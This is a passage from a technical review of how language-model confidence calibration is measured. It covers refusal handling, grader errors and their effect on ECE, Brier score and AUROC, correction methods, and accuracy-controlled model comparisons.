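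A parser can also extract the wrong number. DeepSeek-R1's responses include its reasoning, and the Atlas parser took the first confidence value it found there. This value differed from the model's final confidence on 82 questions, but using the final values only changed AUROC from 0.769 to 0.766.

### Refusals and other missing answers

A model may also decline to answer. Suppose it declines 20 of 100 questions and answers the other 80 with a confidence of 0.85 each, getting 60 right. The table shows its accuracy and ECE under different rules for scoring the declined questions, with a separate bin for each confidence value. The last row shows the results if the model had instead guessed on those 20 questions with the same confidence and got five right.

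| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Count as wrong, confidence 0 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Count as wrong, fill in 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Count as wrong, fill in 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| No refusals, the model guesses | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Leaving out refusals makes the model look more accurate and better calibrated than if it had guessed, because it removes the model's hardest questions from the test. If the model declines often in medicine and never in trivia, its medical score covers only the questions it answered. Counting a refusal as wrong with zero confidence keeps all the questions, but ECE then rewards refusals, since each one counts as a perfectly calibrated wrong answer.

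Accuracy depends on how refusals are counted. In the first test by Feng and colleagues, 115 answers were right, 26 were wrong and 37 were refusals. Accuracy is 82% if the refusals are excluded and 65% if they count as failures.

When confidence is measured by agreement over repeated runs, the effect of a refusal can depend on which run it occurs in. Yang and colleagues use ten runs and skip a question if the model doesn't attempt it in the first. A missing answer in a later run counts as disagreement and lowers the confidence.

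Some of the language-model judges that Feng and colleagues examined could also decline to score an answer by returning "cannot judge", and 79% to 89% of the answers they declined to score were right. Dropping these answers would lower measured accuracy. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of answers, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored nearly all of them.

Some benchmarks measure refusals directly. AA-Omniscience, the six-domain benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, reports a hallucination rate. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The model in the example has 20 wrong answers and 20 refusals, so its rate is 50%. If it never abstained, its rate would be 100%, regardless of its accuracy.

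This rate can be calculated without stated confidence, but it doesn't measure calibration and can mislead when comparing domains. Suppose the same model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly in an easier domain, gets four wrong and declines one. Its hallucination rate is 80%, although a user would see only four wrong answers instead of 20. The rate also ignores whether the model could have answered the questions it declined, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score of 0%.

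## What grading errors do to each metric

A grader's miss rate, β, is the share of right answers it marks wrong. Its false-pass rate, α, is the share of wrong answers it marks right. If neither rate depends on the model's confidence, simple formulas give the effect of grading errors on each metric.

The grader passes a share 1 − β of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones, so the measured accuracy a′ is

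$$a' = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha = \alpha + a(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Whether grading errors raise or lower measured accuracy depends on the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers (α) and fails 10% of right ones (β). This judge overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it above that, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out at an accuracy of α/(α + β). Grading errors also multiply differences in accuracy by 1 − α − β, so this judge would turn a 10-point lead into a 6-point one.

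The model's confidence doesn't change, so the overconfidence gap grows by as much as measured accuracy falls:

$$a - a' = a\beta - (1-a)\alpha$$

For ECE, the same formula applies within each bin, with the bin's accuracy in place of a. A strict grader, which errs mostly by marking right answers wrong, lowers measured accuracy most in the bins where true accuracy is highest. It makes a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident and can give an underconfident model an ECE of zero.

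In the Brier score, marking a right answer with confidence c wrong changes its squared error from (1 − c)² to c², which adds 2c − 1 to the sum of squared errors. That is 0.8 for an answer with 0.9 confidence and nothing for one with 0.5. Each wrong answer that passes changes the sum by 1 − 2c, so passing a confident mistake improves the score. With μ₁ and μ₀ as the mean confidence on truly right and truly wrong answers, the expected change in the Brier score is

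$$\Delta\mathrm{Brier} = a\beta\,(2\mu_1-1) - (1-a)\alpha\,(2\mu_0-1)$$

### Why the AUROC error depends on accuracy

AUROC compares an answer graded right with an answer graded wrong. Let π be the share of truly right answers among those graded right, and π′ the share among those graded wrong. A perfect grader has π = 1 and π′ = 0. With an imperfect one, a random pair falls into one of four cases:

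| Answer graded right is truly | Answer graded wrong is truly | Probability | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | π(1 − π′) | AUROC |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − π)π′ | 1 − AUROC |
| Right | Right | ππ′ | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − π)(1 − π′) | 0.5 |

The last column counts ties as half. Adding up the cases gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}' - \tfrac12 = (\pi-\pi')\left(\mathrm{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right), \qquad \pi-\pi' = \frac{a(1-a)(1-\alpha-\beta)}{a'(1-a')}$$

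The first part is a known result about training classifiers on faulty labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a more general form of it. The second part shows that the shrinkage depends on both the model's accuracy and the grader's error rates.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, AUROC(1 − 2p) + p, for a grader that flips each label with probability p. This formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it leaves out the dependence on accuracy. With p = 0.1, it turns a true AUROC of 0.80 into 0.74, but at 90% accuracy the full formula gives 0.65.

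*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) concludes that grading errors unrelated to confidence don't change which confidence method has the higher AUROC, apart from chance variation. This is true when the methods score the same answers, because all their AUROCs shrink by the same factor, but not when comparing two models or two domains with different accuracy.

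### One grader, two domains

Suppose β = 0.20 and α = 0.02, which are close to the rates of 0.198 and 0.027 that Feng and colleagues measured for a language model giving yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how this grader's errors change the measured results for a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 at several levels of accuracy.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Growth in overconfidence gap | Measured AUROC |
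|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.332 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.112 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.644 | 0.156 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.722 | 0.178 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.761 | 0.189 | 0.56 |

A model that is perfectly calibrated in two domains, with 80% accuracy in the first and 40% in the second, will seem overconfident by 15.6 points in the first and 6.8 points in the second. Its AUROC will also look lower in the first domain, at 0.66 compared with 0.75. Grading errors alone cause both differences, even though the grader's error rates are the same in both domains.

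In the easier domain, a much larger share of the answers the grader marks wrong are really right. Of 1,000 answers at 80% accuracy, the grader marks 356 wrong, and 160 of those (45%) are really right. At 40% accuracy, it marks 668 wrong, and 80 of those (12%) are really right.

A strict grader can hide a real hard-easy effect because it adds more false overconfidence in easy domains than in hard ones. A lenient grader adds false underconfidence, and adds more of it in hard domains. If the grader's two error rates were swapped, the same true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.76 at 80% accuracy and 0.72 at 40%.

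Grading errors can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80, and another has 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70. With the strict grader, the first model's measured AUROC falls to 0.60 and the second's to 0.65.

For Model B in the invented example, the strict grader would raise ECE from 0.06 to 0.14 in the familiar domain and from 0.26 to 0.33 in the unfamiliar one. It would double the Brier score in the familiar domain, from 0.106 to 0.213, but raise it only from 0.282 to 0.318 in the unfamiliar one, so the difference in Brier score between the domains would shrink by more than a third.

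### When errors depend on confidence

These formulas no longer hold if the grader is more likely to make mistakes at some levels of confidence than at others. Suppose a grader misses 16 of Model B's 80 right answers in the familiar domain and passes no wrong ones. The miss rate is 20% whichever 16 it misses, but the metrics vary widely:

| Right answers that the grader misses | Measured accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
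|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.106 | 0.84 |
| 16 at random (expected values) | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.213 | 0.69 |
| The 16 with the lowest confidence | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.130 | 0.92 |
| 16 with confidence 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.234 | 0.63 |

Grading errors inflate AUROC if the correct answers that the grader marks wrong are the ones in which the model had the least confidence. This happened with Mistral under Cacioli's original grader.

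Answer length can produce this pattern. A common measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and because each probability is below 1, longer answers tend to get lower confidence. Some graders also penalise length. For example, the F1 version of ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and lowers the score for extra words. A long correct answer may then get both low confidence and a "wrong" label.

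Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight confidence methods, four question sets, four models of about 7 billion parameters and seven graders. They prompted the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the confidence methods. As a check, they used answer length as a measure of uncertainty. It did about as well as the confidence methods under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last under language-model judges.

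Four people labeled each of 450 answers to test which automatic graders were reliable. Language-model judges agreed with these labels best. The recall version of ROUGE-L, which ignores extra words in the answer, came next, but a model could raise its score by listing several answers.

Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend language-model judges, though these judges may share other biases with a confidence method. For instance, unusual wording could lower a model's confidence and also make a judge more likely to reject the answer. Using the same model as judge and as part of the confidence method is especially risky, because its mistakes as a judge may match its mistakes in assigning confidence.

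These effects matter when comparing domains because typical answer length differs between them. A length-biased grader may have little effect on trivia questions with one-word answers but a large effect in law or medicine, where answers often need a sentence.

### Poor graders hurt the best methods most

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on confidence in generated text, published from 2020 to March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. Only six used human labels, and only 14 of the other 61 checked their automated grader against human judgement. The most common graders were language-model judges (26 papers), followed by word-overlap scores (19) and exact or fuzzy matching (14). Forty papers reported AUROC, 26 ECE and ten the Brier score.

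The two researchers then measured the damage that automated graders can do. Four small open models, two Llama and two Qwen, answered 100 questions from TriviaQA, 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, and 100 unambiguous ones from AmbigQA. This gave 12 sets of 100 answers, one for each combination of model and question set. One researcher labelled all the answers, and the other relabelled two of the 12 sets. Their agreement was 0.88 on trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

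For every answer, they computed seven confidence measures:

- the probability of the whole answer
- the same probability adjusted for length
- the entropy (spread) of ten sampled answers
- the entropy of the samples after grouping those with the same meaning
- the share of samples that don't contradict the answer
- P(True)
- stated confidence

The graders included exact match, several overlap and similarity scores with different cut-offs, and two language-model judges. Ilia and Aziz rated each grader by its F1 score against the human labels. F1 combines the share of correct answers that the grader passes with the share of passed answers that are correct. They called a grader good if it scored above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3. In each combination, they used the human labels to find the confidence methods with the best, middle and worst AUROC, then recorded how each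 method's AUROC changed under automated grading. The table averages their results over the combinations.

| | Best method | Middle method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with human labels | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Change with good graders | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Change with medium graders | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Change with bad graders | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

With bad graders, the method that is actually worst averages an AUROC of about 0.70, while the method that is actually best averages only 0.65. For Llama 8B on ambiguous questions, P(True) was the best method with an AUROC of 0.79, but bad graders lowered its AUROC by 0.37.

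Some of the drop in the best methods' AUROC would occur even if grading errors were unrelated to confidence, because such errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 and have a larger effect the further it is from 0.5. But they can't systematically raise a method from 0.58 to 0.70 or change the order of the methods. The rise for the worst methods therefore suggests that many of the graders' mistakes depended on confidence. Part of the rise may be chance, since each AUROC comes from only 100 answers and choosing the best and worst of seven methods favours extreme results.

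The effect of bad graders also varied by type of method: they lowered the best method's AUROC in all six combinations where that method was stated confidence or P(True), and raised it in all three where it was a token-probability method. Conventional wording may raise both overlap scores and token probabilities, which could explain the increase. Length alone can't explain it, because the token-probability method was length-adjusted in two of the three combinations.

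A grader's F1 score only roughly predicted whether it would rank the confidence methods correctly. Even graders with F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9 differed in how closely their rankings matched the human ranking. Two graders can make the same number of mistakes, but on answers with different confidence. On trivia answers from Llama 8B, for example, a ROUGE-L grader appeared to penalise stated confidence more than the language-model judges did, while GPT-5.4-mini appeared to penalise answer probability more.

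Ilia and Aziz conclude that checking a grader's accuracy isn't enough, and that researchers should also compare the AUROCs it produces with those from human labels, using the same models, questions and confidence methods as the main study. They call it a gamble to reuse a grader because it worked in someone else's paper. Their results cover only short factual answers from small models, so the size of the effect may differ for current large models.

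### Combining several graders

If different graders favour different uncertainty measures, a researcher can make a measure look better by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this by picking the most flattering grader for each of 14 measures. Thirteen of them ranked in the top three more often than under an average of language-model judges. Even answer length ranked in the top three 56% of the time instead of 31%.

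One proposal is to calculate AUROC separately with each of several judges, varying the model and the prompt, and report the average. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result was as high as 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging any four independent draws would be expected to halve the standard deviation. The reduction shows that the result depends less on the choice of judge, but not that it is closer to the true AUROC.

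Averaging AUROCs across judges does not remove the shrinkage toward 0.5, because every value being averaged is too low. Taking a majority vote on each label can reduce the shrinkage if the judges make independent mistakes. Three judges, each with a miss rate of β = 0.20 and a false-pass rate of α = 0.02, would together have a miss rate of about 0.10 and almost no false passes. At 80% accuracy, a true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.71 instead of 0.66.

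Judges that use the same faulty reference answer tend to make the same mistake, and neither averaging nor voting removes it. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026), adding questions or taking a majority vote generally won't remove the bias in ECE either.

Disagreement between judges helps find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious labelling problems. One reference answer was "(Wild) at", presumably for "wild cat", and one question asked who became prime minister of Canada "last year". They also suggest tasks that need no judge, such as programming problems with unit tests, but these can't replace questions from a domain like law.

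### Correcting the metrics with human-checked answers

If people check a sample of the graded answers, the researcher can estimate α and β and solve the first formula for true accuracy:

$$\hat a = \frac{a' - \alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. In the example above, it turns the measured accuracies of 0.644 and 0.332 back into 0.80 and 0.40.

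Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the estimated error rates. Suppose a grader with these rates marks 1,000 answers in each domain and people check 100 of them at random. The margin of error is then about ±0.10 in the 80% domain and ±0.08 in the 40% domain. Using only the 100 human labels would give ±0.08 in the 80% domain and ±0.10 in the 40% domain. The correction is therefore worth making only in the harder domain. In the easier domain, the miss rate applies to most of the answers, and 100 checks don't estimate it precisely enough.

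*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. With the rates Feng and colleagues measured for exact match (β = 0.821 and α = 0.010), a one-point error in measured accuracy becomes an error of about six points in the corrected value.

The error rates must also come from the domain where the researcher applies them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right answers differs between the checked sample and the test, provided that α and β stay the same. But the rates often differ between subjects and styles of answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 human-checked pairs of review comments and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the checked pairs consisted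 of two human-written comments, so the paper calls using the rates for such pairs plausible but untested. Using a grader's error rates from trivia to correct its results in medicine similarly assumes that the rates are the same in both domains.

ECE has a similar correction. Hanada and Futami replace each label z with (z − α)/(1 − α − β), which is about 1.26 for an answer graded right and −0.03 for one graded wrong when β = 0.20 and α = 0.02. The average of these values over a bin estimates the bin's true accuracy. To correct AUROC, the researcher can divide its measured distance from 0.5 by π − π′. Both corrections assume that the grader's error rates don't depend on confidence.

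When that assumption fails, correcting accuracy does not fix the other metrics. If the grader misses Model B's 16 least confident right answers, and the researcher knows that β is 0.20 and α is 0, the corrected accuracy is the true 0.80. But the corrected ECE is 0.32, further from the true 0.06 than the uncorrected 0.16, and the corrected AUROC is 1.25, which is impossible. If the grader instead misses 16 right answers with confidence 0.9, the corrected AUROC is 0.74, which is plausible but well below the true 0.84.

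The solution is to estimate grading errors separately at each level of confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a corrected calibration error for classifiers that needs only the average rate of label errors in each bin. For a language model, people can check random samples of the answers graded right and the answers graded wrong in each bin. The researcher can then estimate each bin's true accuracy and use it to recalculate ECE and an approximate AUROC. With five bins and 20 checks per grade in each bin, this takes 200 checks for each model in each domain.

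If the grader is strict and the domain is small, having people recheck every answer graded wrong may be simpler. In the 80% domain, this takes 356 checks per 1,000 answers and corrects 160 of the grader's 164 mistakes, whether or not they depend on confidence. If the remaining four are unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.80 will still be measured as 0.80 after rounding. In the 40% domain, it takes 668 checks per 1,000 answers to correct 80 of 92 mistakes. With a lenient grader, the answers to recheck are the ones graded right.

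## Comparing models and domains at equal accuracy

Since accuracy affects calibration scores, one remedy is to compare models as if they were right equally often. Yang and colleagues, whose algebra for ECE and the Brier score appears above, propose a framework for this, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation). It recalculates the scores in three ways to check whether the model with the better raw score still does better. If it doesn't, they call the result a ranking reversal.

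### Three ways to equalise accuracy

Instance-Aligned calibration keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models have the same accuracy on these questions, so any difference between their calibration scores must come from their confidence.

Distribution-Aligned calibration keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. For a model with accuracy a and a target accuracy t, the weights are

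$$w = \begin{cases} t/a & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-t)/(1-a) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Correct answers then make up a share t of the total weight. Yang and colleagues set t to the accuracy of one of the two models, usually the less accurate one, so that model's score stays the same.

In the unfamiliar domain of the invented example, Model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and Model B gets 40. Reweighting A's answers to match B's accuracy gives each right answer a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. A's weighted accuracy is then 0.40, but its confidence is still 0.85 on every answer, so its ECE rises to 0.45.

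| Model | Raw ECE | ECE at t = 0.40 | Raw Brier score | Brier score at t = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.2325 | 0.4425 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

The models' ranking reverses on both metrics when they are compared at equal accuracy. For the Brier score, Yang and colleagues split the raw difference between two models into the difference at the target accuracy and the part due to their different accuracies. Model A's score is worse by 0.16 at equal accuracy, but being right more often improves it by 0.21, so its raw score is better by 0.05. The ranking reverses when the part due to accuracy has the opposite sign to the difference at equal accuracy and a larger magnitude.

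Model B also wins if the target is A's accuracy of 0.70. Its ECE falls to 0.06, while A's stays at 0.15.

Candidate-Aligned calibration has both models judge the same pool of answers, so the correctness labels are the same for both. If one model answered "Sydney" and the other "Canberra", each gives a confidence for both cities. This tests how well each model judges answers it didn't write as well as its own, and it can reveal whether a model favours its own.

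### How often the rankings changed

Three of the eight pairs compare a small and a large model from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS). The other five compare one model under two settings, either with and without thinking before it answers or at high and low reasoning effort. Combining the eight pairs with five question sets and three sources of confidence (a stated number, P(True) and agreement among ten samples) gives 120 combinations. The correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gaps and raw ECE gaps, described earlier, suggested that the rankings would change.

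The table shows the ECE of stated confidence in three of these combinations, with the less accurate model or setting first.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Raw | Reweighted | Shared outcomes only | Same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, TriviaQA | 59.9%, 79.1% | 0.299, 0.189 | 0.299, 0.295 | 0.183, 0.183 | 0.236, 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, TriviaQA | 41.4%, 71.7% | 0.328, 0.206 | 0.328, 0.400 | 0.270, 0.276 | 0.284, 0.186 |
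| Qwen3 32B without and with thinking, MMLU-Pro | 76.6%, 88.6% | 0.181, 0.105 | 0.181, 0.210 | 0.080, 0.100 | 0.137, 0.144 |

The larger Llama model's lead of 0.11 nearly disappears under reweighting. The larger Qwen2.5 model is clearly worse calibrated than the smaller one under reweighting and very slightly worse on shared outcomes, but it remains well ahead when both models judge the same candidates. For Qwen3 32B, thinking improves raw ECE, but calibration is better without thinking under all three adjustments.

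Reversal rates varied widely with the setting. In comparisons of small and large models, they ranged from 0% to 53%. In comparisons of thinking modes, they reached 65% for agreement among samples when both models judged the same candidates, and 60% for stated confidence under reweighting. Each rate is based on few comparisons. For model size, there were only 15 (three pairs of models on five question sets), so one more reversal would raise the rate by about 7 points.

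Many of the reversals are also uncertain. Across both metrics and all three adjustments, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 stayed reversed in at least 95% of the resamples. For ECE, at least one adjustment reversed the ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations, but only 31 met a stricter test, in which the raw and adjusted differences had opposite signs and both confidence intervals excluded zero. For the Brier score, the corresponding counts were 84 and 45.

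The published scores for one of the size pairs look wrong. At high reasoning effort on MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B have accuracies of 86.7% and 88.2%, and their stated confidence has raw ECEs of 0.079 and 0.063. Matching accuracies this close should barely change the ECEs, but the reweighted values are 0.190 and 0.090. These values also appear in the comparisons of each model with its own low-effort mode, where the target accuracies were about 75% and 85%. The scores repeat in the same way on the other four question sets. The two models were therefore probably not compared at equal accuracy, and if the reversal rates use these scores, a third of the size comparisons are affected.

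Reversals were much less common when the two accuracies differed by less than 0.1, but above that they didn't keep increasing with the gap. Reversals also varied with the type of question. For agreement among samples, reweighting reversed 6% of the rankings on the two sets of factual questions and 42% on the three reasoning sets.

In 79% of combinations, reweighting and shared outcomes agreed on whether the ECE ranking had reversed, but judging the same candidates often gave a different result. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend reweighting as the default, because it uses the whole sample, and shared outcomes as a check. They treat the shared-candidate comparison as a diagnostic.

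The first two adjustments can also be extended to tasks with partial credit. Qwen2.5 72B had a lower raw ECE than the 7B model, by 0.058 on instruction-following prompts and 0.080 on programming problems. After reweighting, the 7B model had the lower ECE, by 0.031 and 0.085 respectively.

### Why a calibrated model stops being calibrated

Reweighting changes the accuracy at each confidence level as well as overall. Among answers with confidence c, it multiplies the number of right ones by t/a and the number of wrong ones by (1 − t)/(1 − a). By Bayes' rule, the odds of being right therefore change by the same factor k at every confidence level:

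$$\text{new odds}(c) = k\cdot\text{old odds}(c), \qquad k = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by k makes a calibrated model miscalibrated, unless k = 1 or the model's only confidences are 0 and 1. In the familiar domain, Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. Matching Model B's accuracy of 0.80 requires a k of about 0.71, which lowers A's odds from 5.67 to 4. A's ECE then rises from 0 to 0.05, although its confidence exactly matched its accuracy on the questions it answered.

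The adjustment can make one model look better calibrated than another when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose one model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time, while another assigns 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0 before the adjustment. At a target of 0.60, the stronger model's ECE is 0.25 and the weaker one's is 0. At a target of 0.85, these values are reversed. Using the weaker model's accuracy as the target, as Yang and colleagues usually do, penalises the stronger model for confidence that matched its accuracy.

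The same problem arises when a classifier is used on new data. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities usually depend on how common each class was in its training data, so they may be miscalibrated on data with different class frequencies. The standard solution, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes, is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its frequency in the new data to its frequency in the training data, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

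One version of reweighting that includes this step comes from speaker recognition, where a system estimates whether a particular person is talking in a recording. In *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, Brümmer and Doddington (2013) weight the recordings with and without the person to match a chosen base rate, much as ACE weights right and wrong answers. But their system outputs a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate. They combine this ratio with the chosen base rate to get a probability, which they then score.

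A similar step for language models would convert each stated confidence to odds and multiply those odds by k. In the unfamiliar domain, a target of 0.40 would lower Model A's confidence of 0.85 to 0.62. The table compares the two versions of reweighting.

| Target accuracy | Confidence | ECE of Model A | ECE of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (B's accuracy) | As stated | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 (B's accuracy) | Updated by k | 0.22 | 0.26 |
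| 0.70 (A's accuracy) | As stated | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 (A's accuracy) | Updated by k | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Model B scores better at both targets when stated confidence is left unchanged, but Model A scores better at both when confidence is updated, so the reversal appears only without the update. ACE estimates how the models would score if their accuracy changed but their stated confidence did not. The updated version assumes that they adjust their confidence fully to the change, so a calibrated model keeps its ECE of 0. A real model probably falls somewhere between the two. The LifeEval results suggest that many chat models are closer to the ACE case, since their confidence responded only weakly to difficulty.

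### What happens when weights depend on the outcome

Forecasting researchers have long warned against evaluating forecasts only on cases selected by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulates a forecaster who makes the best possible predictions and an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to each of them. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error is about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error is smaller (1.61 against 2.12), so an evaluation limited to those cases would favor the worse forecaster.

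They also recount a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. This applies to the reweighted Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the confidence with the best expected score is no longer p but

$$c^{*} = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

For a model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a target of 0.40, k is 0.29, and an answer that is right 70% of the time scores best at a confidence of 0.40. Training a model to do well on this score would make it badly underconfident. Yang and colleagues propose ACE only as a diagnostic tool, and the underconfidence is a good reason not to use it for training.

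The weights are safe for comparing models only under an assumption that Yang and colleagues call conditional exchangeability: if a model's accuracy changed, the distribution of confidence would stay the same among its right answers and among its wrong ones. This is unlikely if accuracy falls because the questions are harder, since a model whose confidence falls with difficulty will be less confident even when it is right. After reweighting to 40% accuracy, Model B's familiar-domain answers with confidence 0.9 are right 79% of the time. In the unfamiliar domain, where B's actual accuracy is 40%, answers with that confidence are right 60% of the time.

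Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, treating the choice of model as the treatment, correctness as the confounder and the calibration loss as the outcome. But correctness is a mediator, because the choice of model affects whether an answer is right, which then affects the loss. A confounder would have to influence which model wrote the answer, and correctness doesn't. The paper also describes some of the gains from thinking as mediated by better accuracy. Adjusting for a mediator can be useful for estimating the part of the effect that doesn't pass through accuracy, but the estimate is biased if something else, such as question difficulty, affects both correctness and confidence.

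Reweighting also makes scores noisier, because a few wrong answers may carry much of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which for these weights is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{t^2/a + (1-t)^2/(1-a)}$$

At a target accuracy of 0.40, Model A's 100 answers in the unfamiliar domain have an effective size of about 70. For a model with 95% accuracy and a target of 0.60, 100 answers have an effective size of only 28, because the five wrong answers carry 40% of the weight. In the ACE experiments, the median effective size was 90% of the original, but the lowest was 14%.

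The weights can magnify grading errors in the same way. The strict grader from the previous section marks a fifth of correct answers as wrong, so almost half of the "wrong" answers in the 80% domain are actually correct. Lowering the target accuracy gives these mislabelled answers more weight.

### What is lost with the disagreements

Keeping only the questions on which both models have the same outcome avoids weights, but it changes the set of questions. In the ACE experiments, this kept a median of 78% of questions, with a minimum of 55%. The remaining questions tend to be easy enough for both models or too hard for both, because questions that only the stronger model can answer drop out.

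The resulting accuracy also depends on how the two models' mistakes overlap. Based on the published accuracies and the number of questions kept, the two Qwen2.5 models were both about 60% accurate on their shared TriviaQA outcomes, while reweighting compared them at 41%. That difference may explain why the smaller model won by 0.07 under reweighting but by less than 0.01 on shared outcomes. For Qwen3 32B on MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the shared outcomes was about 89%, slightly higher than either mode's accuracy on the full set.

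The invented example shows how much the selection can matter. Suppose Model A correctly answered every question that Model B did in the unfamiliar domain. Dropping the 30 questions that only Model A got right leaves 40 that both got right and 30 that both got wrong. Model A's ECE on these 70 questions is 0.28. Model B's is 0.11 if the shared errors are a random half of its 60 mistakes, but 0.19 if they include all 16 of the mistakes it made with 0.9 confidence. The higher value could occur if the shared errors were common misconceptions that both models had learned.

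Some evidence suggests that confidence is least informative where models disagree. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared their yes-or-no replies with their results. The relationship between confidence and performance collapsed when they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. Once they accounted for differences in overall accuracy, the more confident of two models was hardly more likely to do better.

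If this holds for other kinds of confidence, comparing models only on questions with shared outcomes makes their confidence look better than it is. The comparison keeps questions where a general sense of difficulty is enough to predict the outcome, and drops those that could show whether a model's confidence reflects its own strengths. But Moran and Whiting mostly measured confidence before the model answered, and removed questions on which all 20 models agreed, so the effect may be weaker for confidence in a finished answer and when only two models have to agree.

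Questions that both models get wrong are also more likely to have faulty reference answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions, 107 of which every model missed. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of these (61%), but for only 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a set of images, where 11% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on images that all 66 classifiers missed.

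Faulty keys probably explain a smaller share of the misses when only two models have to miss a question than when twelve or 66 do, but the bias is in the same direction. When the key is wrong and both models confidently give the right answer, both look overconfident, and the better-informed model may be the more confident one. It therefore makes sense to check the keys of the questions both models missed before comparing shared outcomes.

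Another option is to control for the difficulty of the question instead of its outcome. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for AUROC by comparing right and wrong attempts only at similar levels of difficulty. Over nine benchmarks and four models, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 under this control, and the paper's own method, which draws on past experience, had 0.79. The control reduced the method's lead from 0.08 to 0.05, so part of the original lead came from differences in difficulty. This approach doesn't select questions by whether the two models agreed, but it needs a separate estimate of difficulty. It also works poorly when a model gets nearly everything right, because few comparable pairs remain, as happened on one coding benchmark with 89% accuracy.

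### One model in two domains

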